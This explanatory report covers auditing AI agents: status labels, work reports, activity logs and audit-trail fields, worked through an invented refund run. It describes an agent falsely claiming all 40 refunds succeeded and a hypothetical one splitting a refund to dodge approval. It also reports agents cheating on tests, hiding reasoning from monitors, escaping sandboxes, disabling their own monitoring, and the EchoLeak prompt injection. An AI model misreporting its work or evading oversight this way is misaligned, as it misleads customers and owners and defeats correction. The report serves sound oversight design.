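# Reporting and Auditing the Work of AI Agents: Automatic Status, Written Reports and Activity Logs

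## What logs, statuses, work reports and audit trails are

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input at each step. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as edit a file, query a database or issue a payment. One task can take dozens of calls, and usually nobody watches them as they happen.

People therefore find out afterwards what an agent did, from several kinds of record. An activity log lists the events of one or more sessions in time order, where a session is one continuous run of an agent from its first instruction to its end. A status is a short label such as "working" or "complete". A work report is the agent's own written account of what it did, and a manual report is a person's account of the same work. An audit trail is a log that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later establish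 what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that in software development the work report often becomes the main account of what changed, because developers rarely follow each action.

### One run from instruction to final message

In an invented example, a company has overcharged 40 customers. Helen Marsh, who runs customer support, asks an agent to refund them. She is the task's owner, the named person accountable for it. The agent makes 40 refund calls. 37 succeed, including one for $260 that goes through only after Marsh approves it. Two time out, and one, for $450, is refused because nobody approved it. The agent states in its final message that it has issued all 40 refunds.

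*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them for programming, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is all the software around the model. It builds the model's prompts, runs the tool calls, returns the results and applies the permission rules. (Programmers also use "harness" for a different thing, the software that runs agents against benchmarks.) The smallest harness in the paper has about 100 lines of code and one tool, and it keeps its history as a plain list of messages. Another, OpenHands, builds the whole run on a persistent log of events. The same model can therefore leave a sparse or detailed record, depending on the harness.

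According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents, the harness first sends the model the instruction, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model returns text, one or more tool calls, or both. The harness checks each call against the permission rules, runs the calls that pass, and sends the results back to the model for its next step. If the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

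The loop ends when the model produces a response with no tool call. The harness delivers that text as the final result and labels the run "success", unless an error or a limit on cost or turns stopped the loop early. The harness would label Marsh's run "success" because the model stopped calling tools, whatever had happened to the $450.

An agent can also pass part of its task to another agent. The delegation chain runs from the person who asked for the work, through each agent that passed it on, to the agent that acted. In the setup that Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes, a subagent normally starts without the parent agent's conversation and works from a prompt that the parent writes. The parent receives only the subagent's final message, not its tool calls or their results, and may summarise that message again for the user. If the refund agent had given half its list to a subagent,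 Marsh would have learned of a timeout in that half only if the subagent had mentioned it and the refund agent had then repeated it.

### Which part of the run can observe what

No single participant has the whole picture. The table sets out the position in the refund case, with a subagent added.

| Participant | What reaches it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The instruction and whatever results the harness returns | The payment ledger; the full text of older messages once the harness has condensed them to save space |
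| Harness | Every call and result that passes through it | What the payment service did after a connection failed |
| Payment service | The requests that arrive, and its own ledger | Marsh's instruction; whether its reply got back |
| Subagent | The prompt from its parent | The parent's conversation with Marsh |
| Parent agent | The subagent's final message | The subagent's calls and results |
| Marsh | Approval requests, the status, the final message | The steps in between, unless she opens the log |

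Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, written for programmers who use its payment service, warns that after a connection fails, the client might not know whether Stripe received or executed the request, and that reconnecting does not settle the question. In the two timeouts, the model and the harness both have only the word "timeout", so each customer may or may not have the money. Only an end-state check, a test of the affected system itself, can settle this, and here that means checking the ledger.

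A poorly placed log can make it hard to identify what kind of failure occurred. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted agent service in which the harness, the session and the workspace for running code shared one container, a sealed software environment. From the stream of events, engineers could not tell a bug in the harness from a lost network packet or a container that had gone offline. Anthropic then separated the three and moved the session log outside the harness, so that the log survives when the harness crashes. A separate proxy now fetches passwords and access tokens for custom tools, so the harness never handles them. This is good for security, but a record of which credential a payment used would have to come from the proxy.

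### The same run in four forms

An excerpt from the refund run's log might look like this. The event names come from Anthropic's *Session event stream*, and the rest is invented.

```
10:02:11  agent.tool_use          e118  refund C-017  $260.00  permission=ask
10:02:11  session.status_idle     requires_action: e118
10:09:40  user.tool_confirmation  e118  allow  (H. Marsh)
10:09:42  agent.tool_result       e118  succeeded
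...
10:11:05  agent.tool_use          e131  refund C-022  $38.50
10:11:35  agent.tool_result       e131  error: timeout
10:11:36  agent.tool_use          e133  refund C-023  $41.00
10:12:06  agent.tool_result       e133  error: timeout
...
10:14:20  agent.tool_use          e152  refund C-031  $450.00  permission=ask
10:14:20  session.status_idle     requires_action: e152
10:44:20  agent.tool_result       e152  refused: no approval
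...
10:46:48  agent.message           "I have issued all 40 refunds."
10:46:48  session.status_idle     end_turn
```

The identifier in the third column shows which lines belong together, so a reader can match Marsh's approval to the $260 payment and to no other. In Anthropic's system, a confirmation event likewise contains "allow" or "deny" and the identifier of the tool call it applies to.

The status on Marsh's screen is one word:

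> Complete

The agent's work report is its final message:

> I have issued all 40 refunds.

Marsh's manual report, which she writes after reading the log, runs as follows:

> 37 of the 40 refunds went through, including one for $260 that I approved. Two calls timed out, and I don't know yet whether those customers have their money. The $450 refund did not go out because nobody approved it. I'll sort out all three by Thursday.

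The number 37 does not appear in the log. Marsh had to count results to get it, which is tedious but possible with 40 calls and 40 results. The log also records the agent's final message as an event. That record is good evidence that the agent made the statement, but earlier lines in the log contradict the statement. In the manual report, Marsh admits what she does not know and promises to deal with it, which only she could do. The report's accuracy depends on whether she opened the log.

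### Three sources of status

"Complete" could have reached Marsh's screen by three routes.

Software can infer a status from events. Linear, a company that makes a tool for tracking software projects, gives each agent session one of six states: pending, active, error, awaiting input, complete or stale. According to Linear's *Developing the Agent Interaction*, Linear sets the state based on the agent's last activity. The agent can also state its own status. Linear lets an agent post a checklist of steps and mark each one as pending, in progress, completed or cancelled, and the agent alone decides when a step is completed. A person can also state the status, as Marsh does by closing the ticket. Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines and SDK* keeps a person in that role, because someone who delegates an issue to an agent remains the issue's assignee and the agent appears as a contributor.

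Inferred and agent-stated labels go wrong in different ways. This difference is easy to miss when both are called "automatic" because they appear without anyone typing them.

An inferred status is wrong when its rule does not fit the events. In Anthropic's event stream, a session goes idle with the reason "end_turn" both when the agent finishes its turn and when a person interrupts it. A dashboard that translates "end_turn" into "complete" will therefore mislabel interrupted runs. Because the same events always produce the same error, an engineer can reproduce it and change the rule.

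A status written by the agent is wrong when the model misreads or overstates its own work, and these errors can vary between runs with much the same events. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the coding agents' reports they sampled. Rewriting a display rule does not fix such errors, so a person or program has to compare the statement with the record or the ledger.

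Linear's session states are partly automatic and partly reported by the agent. Software sets the state, but it does so from activities the agent emits, and one type of activity, the "response", indicates that work is finished or that a final result is available. If the refund agent sent its mistaken message as a response, Linear's software would presumably show "complete" and would be working as designed. Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* say that people should be able to tell at a glance whether an agent is thinking, waiting, executing or finished, and also to inspect the tool calls underneath, which Marsh needs just as much.

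A person's word that the work is done isn't enough by itself, either. If Marsh closes the ticket after reading only the agent's final message, she is just repeating the agent's claim under her own name.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Writers on agents often use the terms accountability, auditability and auditing loosely. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a way that is useful for designing records. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can judge whether the system followed policy and can say who was responsible for any breach. Auditability means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable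 without auditability. This nearly follows from their definitions, since an auditor without evidence cannot reach a defensible verdict.

They say such a verdict answers five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The agent issued the $260 refund, for example, after the harness had paused for about seven minutes and Marsh had allowed the call. If company policy requires a person's approval for a refund of that size, the payment complied. Responsibility runs from Marsh, who asked for the refunds and approved this one, through the agent to the payment tool and the service behind it. The trustworthiness of the evidence depends on whether someone could have altered the log without leaving a trace. The final message, "I have issued all 40 refunds", covers only the first question, and is unreliable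 for three customers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, including while the agent is still running. Such access during the run would have helped Marsh at 10:14, when the $450 request was waiting for an answer.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, define accountability more strictly, as a procedure in which an actor answers to a forum that can question, judge and require correction. A log may be evidence in that procedure, but keeping a log does not create the procedure. In the case of the customer who is owed $450, an auditor with the full log could say exactly why the money never arrived, which satisfies Nian and colleagues' definition. The customer, who cannot open the log and may not know that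 an agent was involved, still has nobody to complain to. Nian and colleagues' definition is better for designing a record, because an engineer can test whether a given record supports a verdict. The organisation decides whether anyone then has to put things right, and better logging will not create that obligation.

### Audit trails and debugging logs

A debugging log and an audit trail can contain the same events. They differ in purpose and in who reads them.

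A debugging log helps the people who build or run an agent find out why it misbehaved. One example is the session viewer described in Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, which only developers and administrators can open. It shows the conversation with every tool call, the raw events in order, and each tool's number of calls, failures and median duration. GitLab, a software development platform, similarly advises people who build agents to put detailed progress in a sessions tab, where users go for troubleshooting, and milestones and summaries in comments that everyone on the task reads.

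An audit trail is for someone who did not build the agent and may have reason to doubt the people who did, such as an internal auditor, a regulator or a customer in a dispute. A developer who looks at the two timeouts wants to know why the payment service took more than 30 seconds to reply, while an auditor reading the same entries wants to know whether the customers have their money and, if not, who should have noticed. The refused $450 refund may not interest the developer at all, because the permission check worked. It is probably the most important entry in the log for the auditor, because two and a half minutes later the agent told its owner that every refund had gone out.

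Most published work on agents serves the developer. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems to see which functions a reader could clearly identify. Monitoring or traces of the agent's actions were clear in 37, but a way for an affected person to challenge an action was clear in only one. The gap is large, though a single researcher did most of the coding and the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail. The counts also describe what companies and researchers publish, and may understate the controls they have. In one of Shi and DiFranzo's examples, a tool history shows that a message was sent, but not which request authorised that recipient or who can retract the message.

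Their remedy is to keep one record of each action and derive separate views from it, all tied to the same action identifier. For refund e152, a developer would get the full trace, Marsh a one-line note that the payment still needs a decision, and the customer a notice with the name of the responsible department and a way to object. This avoids recording everything twice, but the shared record must then meet every reader's needs. It has to include who authorised each action, which a developer fixing a bug often doesn't need, and the company has to keep the record after the bug is fixed.

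## Choosing the events and fields to record

A log's designer has to choose its contents before the first run, because gaps are usually permanent. Nian and colleagues observe that no later analysis can recover a field if every entry omits it and it left no trace in the surviving material. Recording everything, however, fills storage, slows the agent slightly and collects customers' data. A less wasteful method is to start from Nian and colleagues' five questions for an auditor and work back to the fields needed to answer each one.

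The designer also needs a list of events to record. Nian and colleagues build their scheme on "policy-relevant actions", which include tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. The company running the agent draws up this list based on its own situation, independently of any particular set of rules. The refund run has 43 such actions: 40 refund calls, two requests for approval, and Helen Marsh's delegation of the task to the agent.

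To establish what happened in each tool call, an auditor needs the time, the tool's name, the full arguments (the values the agent passed to the tool) and the result. The session, the software versions, and any errors and retries provide context. To judge whether the rules allowed an action, such as a refund, the auditor needs the permissions in force at the time and any approvals and refusals. To determine who was responsible, the auditor needs to know the requester, the owner and the approver. Whether the evidence can be trusted depends more on who writes the log and whether later edits would be detectable than on which fields it contains.

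### The fields and the reason for each

| Field | In the refund run | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Times of request and result | 10:02:11 and 10:09:42 for the $260 refund | Puts events in order and shows how long each took |
| Session and parent session | The refund run, which has no parent | Groups one run's events, and ties a subagent's calls to the agent that started it |
| Agent, model and harness versions | The versions running that morning | Lets an investigator find other runs of a faulty version |
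| Requester | Helen Marsh | Shows whose instruction the agent was following |
| Owner | Helen Marsh | Names the person who must answer for the result, who may not be the requester |
| Permissions in force | Refunds above $200 need approval | Rules change, and an auditor must apply the rule of that day |
| Tool name | refund | Separates a payment from a harmless lookup |
| Full arguments | Customer C-017, $260.00 | Shows who was due what |
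| Result | Succeeded | Separates an attempt from an effect |
| Approvals and refusals, with the approver's name | Marsh allowed the $260 refund at 10:09:40; the harness refused the $450 one at 10:44:20 | Shows whether a person used their authority, and who |
| Retries | None | A second attempt can pay a customer twice or get round a refusal |
| Errors | Timeouts for C-022 and C-023 | Marks effects that somebody still has to check |
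| Final outcome | 37 refunded, 2 unknown, 1 refused | Keeps "the agent stopped" apart from "the work is done" |
| Link from outcome to sessions | From each ledger entry to this session | Lets a person who starts from a complaint find the run |

A log needs separate fields for the requester and the owner. Marsh is both here, but a colleague on her team could have typed the instruction. The log must also keep the agent's identity separate from the requester's. If the refund agent had logged in with Marsh's own password, the payment service would have recorded 37 refunds by Helen Marsh, and nobody could have told from the ledger which ones she had made herself. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, describe recent research as converging on explicit delegation, in which an agent carries proof of who authorised it and for what, and stays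 recognisable as an agent. They add that some systems now create and destroy agents so quickly that permanent credentials are impractical. For those agents, the session and parent session may be the only lasting identification.

Version fields are useful when something breaks. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, has two fields for the language model, one for the model that the harness requested and one for the model that answered. In its example, the request gives a general model name and the answer comes from a dated release. A log with only the requested name would not show that the provider had switched that name to a newer release halfway through a month of refunds. Version fields also help when a company learns that a tool or harness was compromised, because it can search for every session that used it.

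Recording retries helps an auditor see whether an agent got round a rule. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. From a log that holds only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked cleanly or found a way round the rule. Suppose that after the refusal at 10:44:20, the refund agent had sent customer C-031 three refunds of $150, each below the $200 threshold. These would look routine in a log of successful payments, but seeing the refusal before them would give an auditor reason to look more closely.

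Ordinary logs most often lack the field that links an outcome to its sessions, and Kainan and Hershman make this link the centre of their scheme. They call a transcript that doesn't record what was affected "only a pile of logs". Complaints start from the outcome. When a customer rings about a payment, the person who answers has a ledger entry but no session number. Part of the link can only be recorded late, because some identifiers don't exist when the agent's session begins. In programming, a finished change gets its identifier later, and a refund has no ledger number until the payment service issues one. The log therefore has to take that number from the result of each call to the payment service.

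### Measuring what a log leaves out

Nian and colleagues turn each of their five questions into a dimension, a property that a record can have to a greater or lesser degree, and give each dimension two metrics. To illustrate the metrics, suppose that in the refund run the harness logs only the refund calls, and that the company requires eight fields for every action: time, session, agent version, tool name, arguments, result, permissions in force and approval decision. The log holds the first six of these fields.

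The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

> 40 recorded actions ÷ 43 relevant actions = 93%

Record fidelity is the average share of required fields present, taken over the actions that do appear:

> 6 recorded fields ÷ 8 required fields = 75%

Both figures overstate the log's quality. The three missing actions are the two approval requests and the delegation, which are needed to determine whether the company's rules allowed the large refunds and on whose behalf the agent was working. The coverage rate gives each of them the same weight as a $38.50 refund. Fidelity has a similar weakness, because a log that kept permissions and approvals but dropped arguments and results would also score 75%, even though it would not show which customer had received what.

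Either metric can mislead when used alone. If the harness logged the three missing actions with only two fields each, coverage would rise to 100% and fidelity would fall to 72%, even though the log had improved. An engineer could also meet a fidelity target by deleting the entries with the fewest fields.

The other dimensions expose more of what is wrong with a log of calls alone.

| Dimension | Metrics | Score for the 40 calls alone |
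|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate; record fidelity | 93%; 75% |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage, the share of the run's phases that the record reveals; gap burden, the total length of the phases it misses | 3 of 7 phases, or 43%; about 37 minutes |
| Policy checkability | Decidability rate, the share of machine-checkable rules that the record can settle; detection latency, the time from a breach to the moment the record reveals it | 0 of 1, for the approval rule; no breach to time |
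| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness, the share of actions with the whole chain of responsibility; chain depth, the average number of links recovered | 0%; 1.9 of 3 |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength, on a scale from no protection to signed records; verification cost, the time a full check takes | Depends on how the company stores the log |

The seven phases are Marsh's instruction, three stretches of refunding, the two waits for approval that separate them, and the final message. A log of calls shows the three stretches of refunding. It might show that the $260 call took seven and a half minutes, but not that the harness spent that time waiting for a person. The two waits take up 37 of the 45 minutes in the log excerpt, but only a handful of events if measured in steps. Nian and colleagues tell deployers to pick one unit and keep to it, but don't say which. Minutes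 suit this case better because a person should have acted during the long wait over the $450.

Attribution completeness falls to zero because no call can be traced back to Marsh. The chain of responsibility for a refund has three links (the payment tool, the agent and the requester). The log identifies the tool and the agent for 40 actions, but has none of the links for the other three actions. A record can therefore cover 93% of actions without containing a single complete chain.

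Nian and colleagues formally define a run as auditable when every relevant metric clears a threshold the deployer has chosen, but they give no guidance on choosing it. They also have not yet measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system. For now, the metrics are better for comparing two log designs for the same agent than for certifying either one.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

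Some rules are simple enough for a program to check against recorded fields. Nian and colleagues call these structural policies. A check can find that the run complied, that it violated the rule, or that the rule is undecidable (written ⊥) because the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from the record of every step that could help decide it. This follows because deciding the rule requires all its fields, and the relevant records, even combined, lack one.

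They concede that this is "not a deep result", and it does follow almost directly from the word "required". In practice, a company can log ten million calls and still be unable to check a rule if the log format has no field for one of the values the check needs.

Checking the rule that refunds above $200 need prior approval requires the amount, the approval decision, an identifier that links the decision to its refund, and the order in which approval and payment happened. This example assumes that the 38 refunds other than the $260 and $450 ones were each for $200 or less. With a full log, an auditor can confirm that all 40 comply, because the small refunds needed no approval, Marsh approved the $260 refund before it went out, and the $450 refund never went out. Removing one field at a time gives the following results.

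| What the log lacks | Refunds it can still settle | Refunds left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts | 2: the one Marsh approved and the one that the harness refused | 38 |
| Approval decisions | 39 | 1, for $260 |
| Order of approval and payment | 39 | 1, for $260 |

Missing amounts leave the most refunds undecided, because any of the 38 unapproved refunds might have been too large. Missing approval decisions leave only one refund undecided, but it is the only large payment the agent made. The proposition is less detailed than this table because it gives ⊥ for the whole rule in all three cases, so checking each refund separately provides more information from the same log.

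A log can also fail to settle a case when the proposition's condition for undecidability does not hold. If a log kept the amount for 39 refunds but lost it for one unapproved refund, the field would still be present somewhere, so the condition would not hold, but nobody could judge that refund from the log. Checking that a log's format has all the necessary fields is therefore a useful first test, but a company still has to check that the entries are filled in.

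An identifier for each approval shows which request was approved when several are waiting. Only one request was waiting when Marsh clicked "allow" at 10:09:40, so the time alone shows what she approved. If the $260 and $450 requests had been waiting together, an "allow" without an identifier could have belonged to either.

Times can also mislead. The log gives 10:02:11 for the $260 call, seven minutes before Marsh's approval, because that is when the agent asked for the refund. The harness then held the call until she answered. A checking program that treated the request time as the payment time would wrongly report a breach. The record therefore needs separate times for the request, the authorisation and the result.

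Missing entries are also hard to interpret. If the log has no approval for a refund, either nobody approved it or the log doesn't record approvals. More generally, Nian and colleagues say that telling a phase that never occurred from one that went unrecorded is an open measurement problem, and they suggest explicit entries when a phase begins and ends. Explicit refusals help in the same way. The harness recorded "refused: no approval" at 10:44:20, so an auditor doesn't have to infer the lack of approval from a missing entry.

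Many rules that companies care about are not structural. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. Amounts and identifiers can't show whether the agent followed it. Kainan and Hershman would check such rules with a separate program, such as a language model acting as judge, that compares the session log with the rule's wording. They acknowledge that every such program has its own accuracy, so its result is weaker evidence than a comparison of two fields. The program also needs the full text of the agent's messages, which a company that logs only fields won't have.

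### Three lists of fields compared

Companies can start from published lists, although none has become a standard. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement for each business process, naming the outcome and citing the logs of the sessions that produced it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a record for each action. It is a work-in-progress draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and it expires in February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information an investigator needs to find out why an agent caused harm, but does not specify a format for recording it.

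| | Kainan and Hershman | Sharif | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester and owner | Owner mandatory, reviewers optional | No dedicated field for either | Anonymised user identifier |
| Versions | Harness mandatory; agent and model optional | Agent mandatory; model optional | Exact model and system version, with change logs |
| Parent session | Optional | Delegation entry refers to the child session | Session and component identifiers |
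| Arguments and results | In the session log | As hashes only | In full |
| Approvals | Reviewers of the whole process | Escalation and human-override entries | Not listed separately |
| Reasoning | In the session log, if the harness provides it | Optional, as a hash | In full |
| Link from outcome | Mandatory outcome, usually with cited session logs | No dedicated field | Reached through the incident report |

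Of the three formats, only Kainan and Hershman's requires the owner and the outcome. It suits programming better than refunds because it gives each process one outcome and one result, such as "completed" or "failed", and neither word describes 37 refunds, two unknowns and a refusal. The company could treat each refund as a separate process and write 40 statements that all cite the same log.

Kainan and Hershman's example of a customer-support agent has two further weaknesses. It lists a shared team mailbox as the owner, so no named person is accountable. It also lets a company leave out the session logs if they contain another firm's product secrets, which would leave an auditor with a signed statement and little evidence to support it. They describe a design but do not report on its use.

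Sharif's draft is more precise about timing. Every record states whether it was written before, during or after the action, and a refusal or an escalation to a person must be recorded before execution. For the $260 refund, one entry would record the authorisation and a later, linked entry would record the result, which removes the false breach described above. The draft requires such a pair for every payment only in systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, but any company could adopt the practice. The draft also distinguishes between "timeout", "failure" and "denied", which require different responses from Marsh.

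In this format, "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if it is recorded before execution, and that the action worked if it is recorded afterwards. In the refund run, 39 calls received permission and 37 succeeded, so a program that counted every "success" regardless of phase would count at least 76 in a run of 40 refunds.

A bigger obstacle is that the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record. It stores a hash of them instead, a short digital fingerprint from which nobody can read the original. An auditor who has only these records cannot tell whether a refund was for $20 or $2,000, and so cannot apply the $200 rule. The draft lets a company keep the raw data in a separate system and link the two by record number. The auditor then needs both systems, and can use the hash to confirm that the arguments in the raw data are the ones the agent sent. A person who intervenes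 appears under a role or pseudonym, so the company must also keep a list matching these to names. These choices protect customers and staff, but they mean an auditor cannot check the most common kind of rule from the record alone.

Ezell and colleagues want to record more information than either format holds, because they want to find out why an agent failed. The cause may be how its developers built it, the task and information it encountered, or a mistake in how it read or handled something at a particular step. The user's prompt mainly helps identify problems with the task, while the model's reasoning, its actions, and details such as times and identifiers can help identify all three kinds of cause.

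Two items on Ezell and colleagues' list are worth adding to the table of fields. The first is the material that the agent read. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts explain what the flaw allowed, but they say an investigator would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts and the outputs to work out why Copilot followed the instructions. A log of calls without inputs would record the leak but omit the email that caused it.

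The other addition is the state of the tool before, during and after the agent used it. This is the most useful field for the two timeouts. If the harness had checked the ledger after each error and stored the result, the log would show whether customers C-022 and C-023 had received their money.

A company that wants one record for all these purposes could combine the owner and outcome from Kainan and Hershman, the separation of authorisation from result from Sharif, and the full arguments, inputs and tool state from Ezell and colleagues. These last three items add the most to the log's size and to the personal data it holds, so how much of them to record should depend on the stakes. Recording them is easier to justify for an agent that issues payments than for one that sorts email.

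### What providers offer

How much of this a customer can record depends partly on the provider. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's published approach to secure agents covers inputs, tool calls, their parameters, outputs and, "where feasible", intermediate reasoning. OpenAI has called for an action ledger that lets users check what an agent did without approving each step. These are statements of good practice, and a particular product may offer less.

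Alibaba Cloud's ActionTrail service records each time someone creates, changes or retrieves an agent's credentials. This fills a gap in the refund log, which shows that a payment happened but not which credential the agent used. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so the service receiving them can verify that they came from the agent and keep its own record of this. Anthropic's event stream links each approval to a tool call, as the refund log does.

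These descriptions mostly cover what the agent did and which credentials it held. They all omit the accountable owner and a link from a ledger entry back to the session. A customer will probably have to supply both, since the provider doesn't know who in the company is responsible for refunds.

Nian and colleagues offer a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, that a buyer can give to a vendor. It has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing or have become separated from the work. They fill it in for Aegis, a program developed by some of the same researchers that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis records the name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision for each call, and keeps separate entries for calls that it allowed, blocked or held for a person to review. It is weaker on responsibility, because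 it records what made the call directly but only part of the chain above that. It also has no built-in way to recover when logs are missing or separated. Since the developers reported these gaps in their own program, the card is a reasonable benchmark for a vendor who claims to record everything.

### Reasoning traces

The most disputed item is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, argues that a record needs to show why the agent acted as well as what it did, and should link each action to the request that triggered it. Bengio and colleagues likewise advise developers to log how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. This is difficult to put into practice. The sample code in Yu's paper stores the time, session, action name, phase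 and error details, but has no field for the agent's reasoning.

The refund run shows why a company might want to record the trace. The log proves that the agent's final message was wrong, but it doesn't show why. Ezell and colleagues classify such errors by the step at which they arise, without assuming that a model thinks as a person does. The agent may have overlooked the refusal, which they would call a failure of observation. It may have taken a timeout to mean that the payment had gone through, which would be a failure of understanding. Or it may have noticed all three problems and written "all 40" anyway, which would be a failure of decision-making. Marsh's company would respond differently in each case, perhaps by changing how the harness displays refusals, rewriting the instructions on timeouts, or taking the agent off payments. The calls and results are identical in all three cases,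 so the company would need the trace to tell them apart.

The trace is also the only field that records plans the agent rejected. If the agent had considered splitting the $450 into three payments and dropped the idea, no other field would show it. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed a plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

The same paper contains many of the arguments against relying on traces. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, and researchers call such traces unfaithful. When developers heavily penalise a model during training for reasoning about cheating, it can learn to keep cheating but leave this out of the trace. A model's developer may also withhold the reasoning from users and from companies building on the model, in which case the harness cannot log it.

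Evidence from late 2026 suggests that traces are becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their working, and they are better than earlier models at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of these changes came faster than they expected. If the trend continues, each stronger model may write out less of its reasoning.

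These results concern what models can do rather than what they usually do at work. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the models left material out because researchers had explicitly told them to, and they still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The report adds that AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. A refund agent with no such instruction may well produce an honest and useful trace, but an auditor may not be able to tell it from a selective one. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

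One of AISI's results is a reason to keep reasoning traces even though they are imperfect. In simulated tests, researchers told models to break out of a restricted computing environment while a monitoring program watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. Recent models escaped without raising an alarm more often than earlier ones. An overseer who discarded the traces would have only the record of actions, which is also becoming harder to interpret.

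Traces are worth recording where the provider supplies them, but they should be stored as statements by the model, separate from the events that the harness or the payment service observed. An investigator can then use a trace to form a theory about the agent's mistake and test that theory against the calls and the ledger. A required field should never be filled from a trace. Even if the agent had written in its reasoning that Marsh had approved the $450 refund, the approval field should have stayed empty, because she had not approved it.

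## Capturing the record outside the agent and making changes detectable

Software can record the events of a run in four places: the agent's own notes, the harness, a proxy that the agent's calls pass through, and the logs of the systems the agent acts on. Each record has different gaps, and different people could alter it.

The agent's notes (its final message, any checklist it keeps and its reasoning trace) contain only what the model wrote, which may be wrong. Sharif's draft allows an agent to keep its own audit records at the two lowest of five trust levels. At the three higher levels, it recommends a separate recording component with its own signing key, because an agent that records itself could omit or change an entry without anyone outside finding out.

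A harness hook is code that the harness runs at a set moment, such as just before or after a tool call. Kainan and Hershman call hooks the direct way to attach a recorder, which can also read the transcript that many harnesses keep. In the refund run, hooks would capture all 40 calls, Helen Marsh's approval and the refusal, but they would miss anything that bypassed the harness. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), who introduced the Aegis program in *AEGIS*, acknowledge that it does not protect against calls made outside the client software it is attached to. If the refund agent wrote a script that contacted the payment service directly, a hook would record the command that started the script but not the payments.

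A recorder in the operating system could fill part of this gap. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes one for scientific computing clusters that intercepts the requests programs make to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This recorder is also called AEGIS, but it is a different program. A recorder like this would log the script's network connection. It would probably not capture the payment amount, because that is sent encrypted, and its log wouldn't show whether Marsh had approved the payment.

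A proxy records traffic without relying on the harness, but it records only what passes through it. A proxy between the harness and the payment service would record only 39 refund requests, because the harness stopped the $450 one. A proxy between the model and the harness would also record the model's request for that refund and the harness's rejection.

The system that the agent acts on keeps its own log, in this case the payment ledger. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) value such records in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* because they show the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports. The ledger is the best evidence of who got paid, but it doesn't record the reason for the payment.

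| Capture point | Captures in the refund run | Misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes | "I have issued all 40 refunds" | The two timeouts and the refusal | The agent |
| Harness hooks | 40 calls, their results, the approval and the refusal | Calls that bypass the harness; what happened after a timeout | Administrators of the machine, and the agent if its tools can reach the log |
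| Proxy before the payment service | 39 requests and 37 replies | The refused call; Marsh's approval | Whoever runs the proxy |
| Payment ledger | Every refund that took effect | The instruction, the approval and the refusal | The payment company |

Kainan and Hershman's rule is to keep the log store and the signing key out of reach of any tool the agent can call. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during tasks and that one had later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that these were internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe.

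### Reconciling the refund log with the payment ledger

Reconciliation means matching two records of the same events, entry by entry, and explaining every difference. Accountants do this with bank statements. For the refund run, the harness log and the payment ledger can match or differ in seven ways.

| Harness log | Payment ledger | Expected number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Refund present | 37 | The customer has the money |
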